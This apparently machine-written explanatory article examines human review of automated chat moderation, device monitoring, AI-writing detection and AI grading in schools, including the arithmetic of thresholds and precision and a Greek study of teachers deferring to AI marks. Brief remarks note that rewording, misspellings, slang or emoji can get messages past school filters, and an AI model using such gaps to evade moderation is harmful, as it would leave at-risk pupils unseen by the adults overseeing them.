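# Human review and trust in automated moderation and grading in education

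## Automated decisions about student writing, and the case for human review

Schools and universities use software to screen messages to classroom chatbots, scan what students type on school laptops, estimate whether an essay came from an AI system, and propose grades. These are automated decisions, meaning judgments about a person or their content that software makes or proposes. The software makes mistakes, and the companies that sell it and the schools that buy it usually try to address this concern with human review, in which a person checks the result.

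A pupil who asks a classroom chatbot for help with a horror story can be flagged for it. Skill Struck, which sells a chatbot for schools, runs each message through an OpenAI filter before passing it to Claude, the Anthropic language model that writes the replies. According to Skill Struck's *FAQ* on flagged chats, updated in January 2026, the filter flags messages that could lead to violent or graphic content, such as "horror, death, monsters". The pupil's teacher then gets an email, and school and district administrators are also notified, according to Skill Struck's *FAQ* on notifications. Skill Struck adds that the same message would pass if someone typed it straight into Claude, because Anthropic's own check takes context into account. The company advises rewording the request or explaining its educational purpose.

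The pupil has done nothing wrong, and the filter may not have malfunctioned either. In OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, the category "violence" covers content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". A monster story can depict all three, so the filter flagged the kind of content OpenAI built it to detect. The school, however, wants to identify children who are in danger or mean harm, and the teacher who receives the email has to judge whether the story is a sign of either.

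### Four kinds of automated decision

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat moderation | Messages a student types to a classroom chatbot | A flag, a block or an alert to an adult | The student, and the adult who has to respond |
| Device monitoring | Searches, emails and documents on school devices and accounts | An alert to school staff | The student, and often the family |
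| AI-writing detection | A submitted essay | A percentage, with suspect passages highlighted | A student who may face a misconduct charge |
| Automated grading | A student's answer, usually with marking criteria | A proposed grade, often with comments | The student whose record carries the grade |

Moderation means deciding which messages, posts or documents to allow, flag, remove or pass to an adult. Chat filters and device monitors both do this, but a chat filter covers only a single tool. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes how the monitoring company Gaggle scans what students search or write around the clock, on school-issued laptops and on personal devices whenever a student logs into a school account. Its algorithm sends a screenshot to the company's staff, who alert the school if they think the matter might be serious. In Vancouver, Washington, a high-school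 student ended up in the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. This is a real case of the monster story, and if Gaggle followed the process it describes, a person had already looked at the screenshot before the school was alerted.

AI-writing detectors produce a number instead of an alert. Turnitin, which also checks essays for copied text, uses a model that scores each sentence in the context of those around it. The teacher sees an overall percentage for the essay. Turnitin stresses that it does not determine whether misconduct occurred and leaves that decision to educators.

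Grading differs from the other automated decisions in this section because it doesn't involve flagging. Every student receives a mark, which can be too high or too low by varying amounts. Grading is included here because a grade is also a judgment of what a student wrote, and because the best experiment so far on teachers as reviewers, a Greek study, concerns grades.

### Flags, thresholds and two kinds of error

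A flag is a mark that software puts on an item that may be harmful, forbidden or dishonest. The flag is usually based on a score. OpenAI's filter returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, and a higher number means higher confidence that the category applies. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence, which counts as a violation, and about 0.38 for graphic violence, which doesn't.

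The threshold is the score above which the software flags an item. Any threshold can produce both false positives, which are items the software flags wrongly, and false negatives, which are items it should have flagged but didn't.

Suppose a filter gives a monster story a score of 0.8, a classmate's veiled threat 0.6 and a question about fractions 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter flags the threat and also the story, which is a false positive. At 0.9 it flags nothing, so the threat is a false negative. At 0.7 it makes both errors, flagging the story and missing the threat. No threshold gets all three messages right, because the filter ranks the story above the threat. Schools hope a human reader will correct the ranking, since moving the threshold only trades one error for the other.

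Some thresholds are built into the software, while others are only advice. MagicSchool, another maker of classroom AI tools, lets administrators choose how strict its filter should be, according to its *AI moderation in schools*. Turnitin shows only an asterisk, with no highlighted text, when its score falls below 20%. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide dates this change to July 2024 and explains it as a way to avoid false positives. Edward Tian, whose company makes the detector GPTZero, says in Michigan Public's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) that scores over 50% warrant a closer look. A teacher who uses both products should be careful, because Turnitin's percentage is a share of the essay's text, while GPTZero's is about how likely it is that a machine wrote the text.

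Scores also change as vendors update their models. OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its filter, so policies based on particular scores may need recalibrating. Turnitin changed the architecture of its detector for English essays in October 2026. A cutoff that suited a school last year may not suit it now, even if the school hasn't changed any settings.

What counts as an error also depends on how "false positive" is defined. Turnitin's *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* defines it as identifying "fully human-written text" as AI-generated. By that definition, an essay whose introduction came from a chatbot can't be a false positive, even if the detector highlights only the paragraphs the student wrote herself. False negatives get less attention, but UW-Superior's *Canvas* guide for instructors mentions both kinds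 of error, noting that a high score isn't necessarily evidence of misconduct and that a low score can't prove a student didn't use AI.

False alarms make missed threats more likely because they change how people respond to alerts. Chris Rohlfs, a data scientist at MagicSchool, explains in Anthropic's *MagicSchool on building a safety layer for millions of student conversations* that educators who get too many flags on normal content stop treating flags as meaningful. The source is an interview with a vendor, published by the vendor's supplier, but the point doesn't depend on whose product is better. A teacher who has learned to delete the alert emails will also delete the one about a real threat, so the school will miss a threat that the software caught.

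### What counts as human review

In human review, a person examines an automated decision and has the power to change it. Reading flagged chats only to tune the filter doesn't count, because it changes none of the decisions about the pupils whose chats were flagged. Nor does being able to overrule a grade count if the reviewer never reads the essay.

Companies use the phrase "human review" for quite different arrangements. Gaggle advertises "human review for every alert" in *K-12 Online Safety Management Software*, and its own staff do the reviewing. Khan Academy, which runs an AI tutor named Khanmigo, acknowledges in *Why did Khanmigo flag my conversation?* that its system sometimes flags appropriate content. It says that human review supplements the automated tools, and describes that review largely as a way to make the system more accurate over time. Turnitin leaves the review to the school.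 It says its score should not be the sole basis for action against a student, and that deciding whether misconduct occurred takes "further scrutiny and human judgment".

MagicSchool's *Student Moderations* answers the question of whether the system will catch every concerning message with "No automated system is a substitute for human judgment". That is surely right, but a teacher who waits for alerts can't judge the messages that the filter misses. She would have to be reading the chats anyway, or know the child well enough to worry without an alert.

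### Trust, reliance and acceptance

People tend to conflate trust, reliance and acceptance when they discuss whether teachers and students "trust" a machine. Trust is the belief that a system or process will judge competently and fairly. Reliance is acting on the system's output, whatever one believes about it. Acceptance is the willingness of an affected person or an onlooker to let a decision stand.

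People can easily rely on a grading program, or accept its grades, without trusting it. A teacher with 120 essays to return might use a program that she thinks is poor. Late on Sunday she skims an essay, sees a proposed 14 out of 20, and clicks confirm, although she would have given it 15 or 16. Anyone who looked only at the gradebook would think she agreed with the program. The student thinks the 14 is unfair but accepts it because she decides that a mark or two isn't worth an argument. An unchanged mark is therefore poor evidence that the mark was right or that anyone trusted it.

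Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with imperfect machines, give the standard account of why this happens. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behavior if circumstances allow. Trust, for them, is an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or mechanical, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to it. Reliance is a behavior, and trust guides it without fully determining it, since workload, time and effort get in between. Their example is an operator who trusts a machine and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on. The teacher on Sunday night is the same case in reverse. (Lee and See would say that the belief in a grader's competence comes first and trust grows out of it, whereas the definition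 above stops at the belief. Nothing in the argument over human review turns on the difference.)

Lee and See want trust to be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the machine can do, so more trust isn't always better. People who trust a machine beyond its abilities misuse it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People who trust a useful machine too little leave it idle, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

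In schools, overreliance, also called automation bias, means following an automated system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026), a synthesis of older automation research for education, pairs automation bias with algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Underreliance can result from algorithm aversion or, more reasonably, from a long run of false alarms.

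Lee and See also ask for specificity, meaning trust that attaches to particular functions of a system and changes with the situation. A teacher might reasonably trust a filter to catch slurs but not to judge fiction. To calibrate her trust this way she needs information, which Lee and See sort into what the machine does, how it works and why someone built it. Teachers mostly know why, because the vendor tells them it is meant to keep children safe. It is much harder to learn how well the filter works from an inbox, which shows every alert but none of the messages the filter missed.

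### The argument in five premises

"A person checks the result" is a compressed argument. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. The machine's errors reach a reviewer.
2. The reviewer notices them.
3. The reviewer's decision takes effect.
4. The person affected can have a remaining error undone.
5. Knowing this, people have good reason to trust the outcome.

If all five premises hold, a school can admit that its software makes mistakes and still ask students to accept it. But each premise can fail independently of the others, and the argument fails if any one of them does.

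In the monster story, the first premise holds because the flag produces an email. It fails for another pupil in the same class, whose message about wanting to disappear scored just under the threshold, so no email goes out. The teacher might open the email about the story, see the word "violence" and call the pupil in without reading further, in which case the error reached her but she didn't notice it. Or she might read the story, enjoy it and dismiss the alert, but her correct decision makes no difference if an administrator who got the same email has already phoned the parents.

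The fourth premise is about what happens after that, when the pupil has missed a lesson and there may be a note in a file. An appeal, which is a request by the person affected that someone examine the decision again, helps only a pupil who knows that the flag exists and whom to ask. As for the fifth premise, the adults might sort everything out quickly and fairly in a meeting that the pupil never hears about. Even though the process worked, she has no particular reason to trust it, because all she knows is that she wrote about a monster and somebody called home.

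Small losses at each step also add up. Suppose nine in ten errors reach a reviewer, she notices nine in ten of those, and nine in ten of her corrections take effect. (These rates are invented and perhaps too high.) Then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, so about 27 in every 100 errors remain after review unless the students affected can get them reversed.

Human review doesn't have to be perfect to be worth keeping, since 73 corrected errors are better than none. But students and parents usually hear a stronger claim than that. A school that counts on a person to catch mistakes may also buy a filter or detector that it would have rejected if the software had to work alone. The review then has to be good enough to make up for the errors that the software introduces.

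## Where the human reviewer stands in the process

The first premise of the argument for human review is that the machine's errors reach a reviewer. Whether they do depends mostly on where the school or vendor places the reviewer in the process. She can read every item before it takes effect, only the items the software flags, a sample, or only the cases someone asks her to look at. "A person checks the result" fairly describes all four arrangements, but they let very different mistakes through.

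### Reading every item first

A reviewer who reads everything before it takes effect can see every error, including those the software did not flag. The LearnLM Team, from Google and the maths platform Eedi, trialled this kind of review in five British secondary schools in 2025 (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). LearnLM, a language model tuned for teaching, drafted chat messages to pupils aged 13 to 15, and one of 17 human tutors approved, edited or rewrote each draft before the pupil saw it.

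The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. They most often stepped in to fix the pacing, because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had the answer and wanted to leave. They found no harmful content and only five factual errors. The true number of errors may be higher, because the tutors counted them by going back over the drafts they had edited or rewritten, which left out any mistakes in drafts they had approved unchanged. A reviewer who sees every item may still miss errors.

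An adult could in principle read every pupil's message, as the tutors did with the AI's, but there are too many. Khanmigo handles an average of 269,000 interactions on a weekday, according to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*. At ten seconds each, reading them would take almost 750 hours a day, or more than ninety people working eight-hour days. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, says in AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education* that "a human just can't monitor those". The pupil would also have to wait for each reply. So the makers of classroom chatbots let software read everything and send people a small part of it.

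### From a typed message to an adult's inbox

What a pupil types goes through several steps before an adult reads an email about it, and a real concern can be lost at each step. The descriptions below are the companies' own accounts of how their systems should work.

The tutor model may respond first by refusing a request, steering the pupil back to the lesson or suggesting a helpline, but none of these responses flags the exchange for human review. At MagicSchool, separate systems handle replies and flags. A product manager there tells Anthropic that one set of Claude-powered tools answers the student while another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checks each message for signs of self-harm or distress. If the tutor answers a sad message kindly and the second model doesn't flag it, the exchange appears to have gone well, but no adult hears about it.

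The classifier, the software that sorts or scores each message, comes next. Khan Academy runs every Khanmigo interaction through a moderation filter and sets its own threshold for each category. DiCerbo illustrates the difficulty with guns, which the company wants to flag except when a pupil is writing an essay about the weapons of the Second World War. MagicSchool says its system considers which tool the student is using, what the assignment is and how the conversation has gone. A pupil who discusses self-harm in a novel shouldn't trigger an alert unless she starts talking about her own feelings. This should prevent many false alerts, but it might also miss a pupil who gives her own feelings to a character, as some unhappy teenagers do.

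The order of the checks also matters. Skill Struck's *Why are my student's chats getting flagged?* describes the setup behind the monster story, in which a cruder general-purpose filter runs before Claude. Claude could have recognised the story as fiction, but it can't overrule the filter. Skill Struck's advice to reword the request gets the pupil her story, but it would work just as well for a pupil who had learned which words trigger an email to the teacher.

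Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?* explains who receives the email alert when Khanmigo flags a message. A parent who gave the child access receives it. In a school district, it goes to the teacher who set the assignment or, if the pupil wasn't working on one, to the primary teachers of all the pupil's synced classes. Co-teachers don't receive it. A parent with a linked account can find the flagged chat in the child's history but isn't notified about it.

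Khan Academy also has a second tier of alerts for serious content, such as violent threats or signs of self-harm. These go to teachers and to any administrators the district has added to a list. Khan Academy's *How are administrators alerted to moderated Khanmigo chats?* states that this list is empty by default, so unless the district adds someone in the settings, only teachers are alerted. The emails teachers receive have the same format whether the pupil swore or threatened to kill someone.

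A message enters the serious tier when OpenAI's filter gives it a high-confidence score, but confidence is a poor measure of severity. A gory story might well score very high for violence, while a message from a pupil saying she won't be needing her locker next term might score low in every category. The administrators' list is best suited to finding pupils who say alarming things in plain words.

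Khan Academy doesn't store pictures that students upload, so an adult reviewing a flagged image sees only an AI-generated description of it. The reviewer is then checking one automated judgment against another. If the software mistook a stage prop for a weapon, the description may well contain the same mistake, and the reviewer has no picture to check it against.

DiCerbo says Khan Academy staff go through all the flags every morning. By then the teacher has already been emailed, so this review can improve the filter but can't spare a pupil the awkward conversation. Another of the company's help pages, *Why was my conversation with Khanmigo flagged?*, attributes the wrong flags to the company's decision to design its tools for "safety, performance, and cost-effectiveness".

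Sown To Grow's software lets students write reflections for their teachers. According to Sown To Grow's *How the Alerts System Works*, explicit or high-confidence messages trigger an alert at once, but an expert reads the less certain ones before any alert goes out. The software flags 2–3% of several hundred thousand reflections a week, and fewer than 1% lead to an alert. Expert review gives schools far fewer false alarms, but any alert for a doubtful reflection written on Friday night has to wait until Monday morning.

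MagicSchool sorts its alerts by urgency. "Urgent" alerts cover self-harm, violence and emotional distress, and a counselor or administrator should look at them promptly. "Flagged" alerts cover things a teacher can look at later, from slurs to random typing. Districts choose which of the most severe categories trigger an email. MagicSchool suggests turning on all the relevant ones, collecting a few weeks of data, and then cutting back where there are too many notifications. This is reasonable advice, but the data won't include messages the system missed, so it will nearly always support cutting back.

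Staff may not be there to read an alert when it arrives. If a teacher leaves a MagicSchool chat room open overnight, pupils can use it and alerts go out at any hour. *Student Safety* describes a blunt fix for SchoolAI's own chatbot: some customers can restrict student chat to set hours, such as 8 to 4, so that staff are around to read the alerts.

### Rare concerns and the arithmetic of flags

Suppose that pupils send a chatbot 50,000 messages a day and that 10 of them are real concerns. (All the numbers here are invented.) The base rate is the share of all items that really are what the software looks for, here 10 in 50,000, or 0.02%. Suppose also that the software has a filter most people would call good, which catches 90% of the real concerns and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless messages.

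Of 50,000 messages a day, 10 raise real concerns, and the system flags 9 of them. It also flags 1% of the 49,990 harmless messages, or about 500. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that were rightly flagged, is therefore 9 out of 509, or under 2%. If each flag takes two minutes to read, reading them all takes about 17 hours a day.

No school can spend 17 hours a day reviewing flagged messages, so the vendor or the district raises the threshold for flagging. The stricter filter might, for example, catch 70% of real concerns and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless messages.

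| Per day | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real concerns flagged | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless messages flagged | about 500 | about 50 |
| Precision | under 2% | about 12% |
| Reading time at two minutes a flag | 17 hours | under 2 hours |
| Real concerns nobody sees | 1 | 3 |

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of real concerns the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags, then

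precision = *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, harmless messages outnumber real concerns so heavily that even a small *f* makes the bottom of the fraction much larger than the top. Improving *c* hardly helps. A filter that caught all ten concerns but still flagged 1% of everything else would have a precision of 2%.

If the school had a perfect reviewer who never misjudged a message, she would read 57 flags under the stricter threshold, dismiss the 50 false ones and act on the other 7. She would still miss the three remaining concerns, because the filter didn't flag them. A person who reads only flagged messages can dismiss flags but can't add any, so the share of real concerns that the filter and reviewer find together (recall) can't be higher than the share the filter caught. It can be lower, however. If she wrongly dismissed one in ten of the real concerns she read, recall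 would drop from 70% to 63%.

Schools need a fairly strict alert threshold to keep human review manageable, but with a stricter threshold, more children never come to the reviewer's attention. This complicates the usual assurance about human review. To staff, the stricter threshold looks like an improvement because they receive fewer alerts and a larger share are worth reading.

The companies handle this trade-off differently. SchoolAI says its system errs towards raising an alert, that an alert "is not a verdict", and that it would rather have a teacher dismiss a flag than miss a moment that matters. MagicSchool is more concerned about false flags. Its staff tell Anthropic that they cut incorrect flags for self-harm and distress threefold, but they give no figure for missed messages. In the example above, a threefold cut would reduce the looser filter's false flags from 500 to about 167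 and raise its precision from under 2% to about 5%, provided it still caught the same nine concerns.

Precision as low as in the invented example occurs in practice. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe automated checks that MagicSchool uses to flag problems in its AI's output, rather than to flag students. Before the team reworked the checks, only 0.6% of the flags were right, so an analyst had to read about 167 flags to find one real failure. Afterwards, 49% were right. The reworked checks still caught every egregious failure in a human-reviewed test set, but the team had built each test case to show an unambiguous violation. The result is therefore little evidence that the checks catch less obvious failures, and less obvious cases are a large part of the worry when flagging students.

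The same arithmetic applies in medicine, where there is much more data. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. The algorithms correctly classified as low risk 91–95% of the people who had neither outcome. The researchers then estimated how an algorithm that flags true cases ten times as often as other people would perform in populations with different base rates. Among people recently discharged from hospital after self-harm, 16% of whom harm themselves again within a year, 66% of its flags for self-harm would be right. In the general population, where the yearly suicide rate is 0.01%, 0.1% of its flags for suicide would be right.

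Reading a message that a pupil has just typed is surely easier than predicting what a patient will do within a year, so those percentages don't carry over to chatbots. But the accuracy assumed for the invented filter was generous. It was 90 times as likely to flag a real concern as a harmless message at the looser threshold and 700 times as likely at the stricter one, whereas the pooled ratios for the medical algorithms ranged from 6.5 to 9.9.

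Rori is a maths tutor on WhatsApp, used mostly by low-income pupils in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. Levonian and Henkel (2024), in *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System*, added a short guided conversation about learning, filtered using a list of curse words and OpenAI's moderation scores. If a message was flagged as low-risk, Rori asked the pupil to continue more appropriately. If it was flagged as high-risk, for example because it showed a sign of self-harm, Rori ended the chat, told the pupil that a real person needed to look at this, and emailed the team.

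Over eleven weeks, pupils sent 54,384 messages, and the filter flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000. The team read all 27 conversations with flagged messages and agreed every time that the pupil's words called for correction. The filter flagged only one message as high-risk, and this was a false positive because the message contained violent language but no sign of self-harm. A human reviewer read it and downgraded it to low risk.

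The best evidence on errors that never reach a reviewer comes from outside schools. The social network Bluesky publishes a log of its moderation labels, which Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) used in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* to check for both wrong labels and harmful posts that went unlabelled. They read 1,000 labelled posts and agreed that 83.7% were harmful. They then read 1,000 posts chosen at random, labelled or not, and judged 27 harmful. Bluesky had labelled 6 of those 27, a recall of 22%.

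All six carried labels of the kind that software applies, mainly to sexual and graphic content. Human moderators apply the other kind, which covers things like threats and intolerance, and they had caught none of the 17 such posts in the sample. Seventeen is a small number, and the researchers judged the posts themselves. Still, they explain convincingly that moderators usually see only what somebody has reported or the system has surfaced, and that neither had happened with these posts.

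### Reading a sample

Singh and colleagues found the missing posts by reading material that nobody had flagged. DiCerbo tells AI for Education that Khan Academy staff similarly read a random sample of unflagged chats to see what the filter is missing. Short of reading everything, random sampling is the only way a reviewer might find any kind of false negative without an alert from the software or a worried adult.

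A reviewer who samples unflagged messages will find few real concerns. Under the looser threshold in the example, only one of the roughly 49,500 unflagged messages contains a real concern. A team that read 500 of them at random every day would have about a 1% chance of finding it, and at two minutes a message, the reading would take as long as reviewing all the flagged messages. Sampling can help a company learn that its filter misses things and fix it, but it is close to useless for reaching the child whose message went unflagged that day.

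A clean sample can also reassure people more than it should. Before releasing their chat widely, Levonian and Henkel tried it in six classrooms, where the filter flagged nothing. They read a random sample of 100 of the 252 conversations and found nothing the filter should have flagged. This is encouraging, but if the filter had missed something in three of the 252 conversations, a random sample of 100 would still have included none of those three about one time in five.

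Reviewers find more mistakes when they check messages that scored close to the software's threshold. For Rori, Levonian built a dashboard that shows staff a histogram of the scores in each category, the highest-scoring messages, and the three messages just above and just below the threshold. It takes a minute to read. If the three messages below the threshold are all threats, the threshold is too high, and if the three above are all harmless stories about monsters, it is probably too low. The dashboard also helps staff reset the thresholds when OpenAI updates the model that produces the scores.

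Levonian and Henkel looked at 48 conversations that the filter had not flagged, but in which at least one message had scored 0.1 or higher out of 1. In 40 of them, a pupil had written something that called for caution or correction. The tutor model responded properly in 37 of the 40, and ignored the remark or equivocated in the other three. A reviewer who read only flagged conversations would have missed all 40.

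But a display of near misses finds only the errors where a relevant score came close to the threshold. In a further test, Singh and colleagues picked out unlabelled Bluesky images that closely resembled labelled ones, and found 36 harmful posts that the automated system had missed. For 22 of them, a relevant score had fallen short of the threshold, sometimes by a wide margin. The other 14 had no relevant score near the threshold, so a display of near misses wouldn't have included them. The image classifier had given them high scores in categories that Bluesky's rules, as far as the researchers could reconstruct them, didn't use.

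School chat filters have similar blind spots. Sown To Grow's software takes account of the emoji a student picks, so a serious reflection paired with a happy face may not trigger an alert. The company adds that misspellings such as "iam depresed" can defeat the algorithm, and that it learned some slang for suicide only because educators wrote in about it. A message that the software can't interpret may score close to zero, far from any threshold where a reviewer checks messages.

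### Waiting for someone to ask

In the last arrangement, the decision takes effect and a person looks at it only if someone objects. Mathspace, a maths platform with an AI tutor called Milo, uses this for its milder penalties. Mathspace's *MiloAI just got safer* describes three levels of risk. A rude message gets a warning. A medium-risk message, such as a request for sexual content, gets a warning and a one-hour block the first time, a twelve-hour block the second time, and a permanent ban after that. A high-risk message, such as a credible threat or a clear statement of self-harm intent, gets an immediate permanent ban and a note from Milo encouraging the pupil to contact a trusted adult or a helpline.

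When a ban is permanent, the teacher gets an email with the transcript and can have the ban lifted by replying. Mathspace mentions no such email for shorter blocks, so a pupil whom the software misjudged twice could lose thirteen hours of tutoring before any adult had a reason to look. A pupil who writes that she wants to hurt herself also loses access to the tutor until her teacher steps in. Mathspace wants to stop a risky conversation from continuing, which is understandable, but to her it may look like a punishment.

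In Mathspace, a separate character called the Mathspace Robot delivers moderation warnings, so that pupils keep seeing the tutor, Milo, as someone who helps and doesn't discipline. Mathspace doesn't claim this as a benefit, but the robot's warning also shows the pupil that software has judged her message, so she can tell her teacher if the judgment was silly. She wouldn't know to object if a filter emailed the teacher without her knowledge.

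Khanmigo users can object through formal channels. Khan Academy's *What are the Community Guidelines for Khanmigo?* says that users who break the rules can lose access, temporarily or permanently, and offers an appeal form for those who think they lost it by mistake. Users who only disagree with a flag can write to the support team. Either way, the reviewer hears only from people who care enough to write, which probably excludes a twelve-year-old who got a puzzled look from her teacher over a flag.

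Appeals rarely reveal false negatives, because nobody appeals against not being flagged, so a third party has to notice them. Sown To Grow lets teachers flag reflections that its algorithm did not, and relies on them to read their students' writing every week regardless of what the algorithm flags.

Reports like these do allow a rough check on a filter. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that nobody can measure recall without finding violations among the items the system left alone, but that confirmed reports put a ceiling on it. If *T* is the number of correct catches and *C* the number of confirmed reports of things the system missed, then in the simplest case

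recall ≤ *T* / (*T* + *C*).

If a school's filter rightly flagged 9 messages last term and teachers found 3 more that it missed, recall was at most 9/12, or 75%. The number of correct catches, *T*, has to include catches by every route. If the school's device monitor had also caught 3 concerns that aren't in the chat filter's log, the correct maximum would be 12/15, or 80%. The formula gives no minimum, because the number of unreported misses is unknown. If no teacher has reported a miss, the formula gives a maximum of 100%, however much the filter missed.

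## Whether teachers catch the machine's mistakes

The second premise of the argument for human review is that reviewers notice the errors that reach them. Schools can rarely check this, because when a teacher confirms a grade, nobody else knows what it should have been. Experimenters can check it by planting an error and measuring how much of it teachers correct. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. On average, the teachers left much of the error uncorrected. When the mark was too low, they corrected less of the error if they thought an AI had given the mark.

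### A planted mark of five out of ten

Each teacher saw one exercise in her own field, with a pupil's work in five parts, a list of which parts were right and which were wrong, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers had chosen the mark, but they told some teachers that it came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithmic grading system. The mark was too harsh in one version of the exercise, where four parts were right and the work deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one part was right and the work deserved 2. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher a version and a stated source for the mark. She then entered the mark she thought the pupil should get.

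The grading mistake was very easy to spot, even for a teacher who knew no Ancient Greek. Each right answer was evidently worth two points, so no mixture of right and wrong answers could add up to 5.

Goulas and colleagues measured what they call the grading fairness gap, which is the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

Suppose the work deserves an 8 and the machine gives it a 5. A teacher who leaves the 5 unchanged has a gap of 3, and one who raises it to 7 has a gap of 1. A teacher who raises it to 9 also has a gap of 1, because the gap doesn't depend on whether the grade is too high or too low.

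| Planted error | Mean gap, "colleague" | Mean gap, "AI" | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

When the error was harsh, teachers who thought they were correcting an AI ended up further from the fair mark than teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22%, and Dolan's (2026) *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* and Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* repeat that figure. The 22% is the adjusted effect, 0.300, divided by 1.384, the average gap from the fair mark among teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague. The unadjusted averages for the two groups differ by 0.200, or about 14%.

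The adjustment compares teachers of the same subject in the same county, and allows for factors such as age, experience and how generously each teacher had marked a sample exercise beforehand. Because the labels were assigned at random, both numbers estimate the same effect, and the adjusted one may well be better. However, the gap between the two group averages is 14%, not 22%. The statistical uncertainty matters more than the choice between the two numbers, because the confidence interval runs from about 8% to about 36%.

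The AI label made no significant difference for lenient errors, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh errors. Goulas and colleagues also analyzed both versions in one statistical model and found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient errors, which is better evidence that direction matters. The harsh result also held when they let the fair mark be a point higher or lower.

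The gaps under the colleague's label are more worrying than the effect of the AI label, which has had most of the attention. If every teacher had accepted the 5, the average gap would have been 3. When teachers thought a colleague had made the error, the gap was still about 1.4 for the harsh error and about 1.9 for the lenient one. So experienced teachers with the right and wrong answers listed in front of them removed, on average, only about half of a harsh error and less than half of a lenient one. The AI label added 0.2 or 0.3 points to gaps that were already several times larger.

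Some of the remaining departures from the checklist may not be mistakes. Every group saw a proposed mark, so we can't tell how much the proposed 5 influenced teachers and how much they would have departed from the checklist without it. In comments at the end of the survey, teachers mentioned illness, learning difficulties and abuse at home as things that affect a grade. One asked how to grade a child from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. A teacher who marks with such cases in mind might deliberately give a 4 to work that earned a 2.

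A wrong final mark doesn't prove that the teacher missed the error, either. She may have counted 8 right answers but settled on 7 because she had already been shown a mark of 5. Goulas and colleagues describe their design as isolating reluctance to override the AI. The pupil loses a point in either case, but a clearer display would help only if the teacher hadn't seen the error, not if she saw it and was reluctant to overrule the AI.

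### Which teachers deferred to the AI

For harsh errors, the AI label had an effect of 0.463 points among teachers under 51, 0.442 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.533 among humanities teachers, and 0.486 among those who rated their technological literacy highly. The effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and maths teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told Monash Business School that the people pushing AI forward in schools "may be the least likely to catch its errors".

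The evidence for this is thin. An effect of the same true size can be significant in one group and not in another, especially after researchers split the sample. Goulas and colleagues say that the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age, and advise caution in interpreting differences between groups. Neither Monash Business School nor Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* repeats this caution.

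The median teacher rated her technological confidence at 4 on a scale from −5 to 5, so the comparison was roughly between confident teachers and very confident ones. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

### Why a harsh mark might stand

After entering a mark, each teacher rated the supposed grader on ability, responsibility, fairness, intent and how well the teacher understood its reasons. Goulas and colleagues concluded from these ratings that perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect of the AI label on harsh errors, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the researchers analysed each one separately. Megalokonomou summarised the finding for Monash Business School by saying that when the AI is strict, "people read that as competence".

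It is an appealing explanation, but it fits badly with the rest of the data. The share for ability comes from multiplying two numbers:

indirect effect = (change in the ability rating due to the AI label) × (change in the gap that goes with a higher ability rating)

The product of the two numbers was positive, at 0.218, so they must have the same sign. The researchers say both are positive, meaning that the AI label raised the ability rating and a higher rating went with a larger gap. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader above the AI on ability, in both the harsh and lenient versions. If the AI label lowered the rating, the other number would have to be negative too, and teachers who rated the grader higher would have corrected its harsh mark more, which is nearly the opposite of the researchers' explanation. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics may have reversed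 one of the signs, but as reported the two statements are hard to reconcile.

The AI's disadvantage on ability was smaller in the harsh version. It seems to have shrunk because the harsh colleague looked worse, not because the harsh AI looked better. Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated a colleague differently depending on whether he was harsh or lenient, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. They take the smaller disadvantage as a sign that harshness makes a grader look competent. Teachers may instead be quick to correct a colleague who seems mean, and not think of a machine as mean. That is also a guess, but it doesn't assume that teachers see harsh software as more competent.

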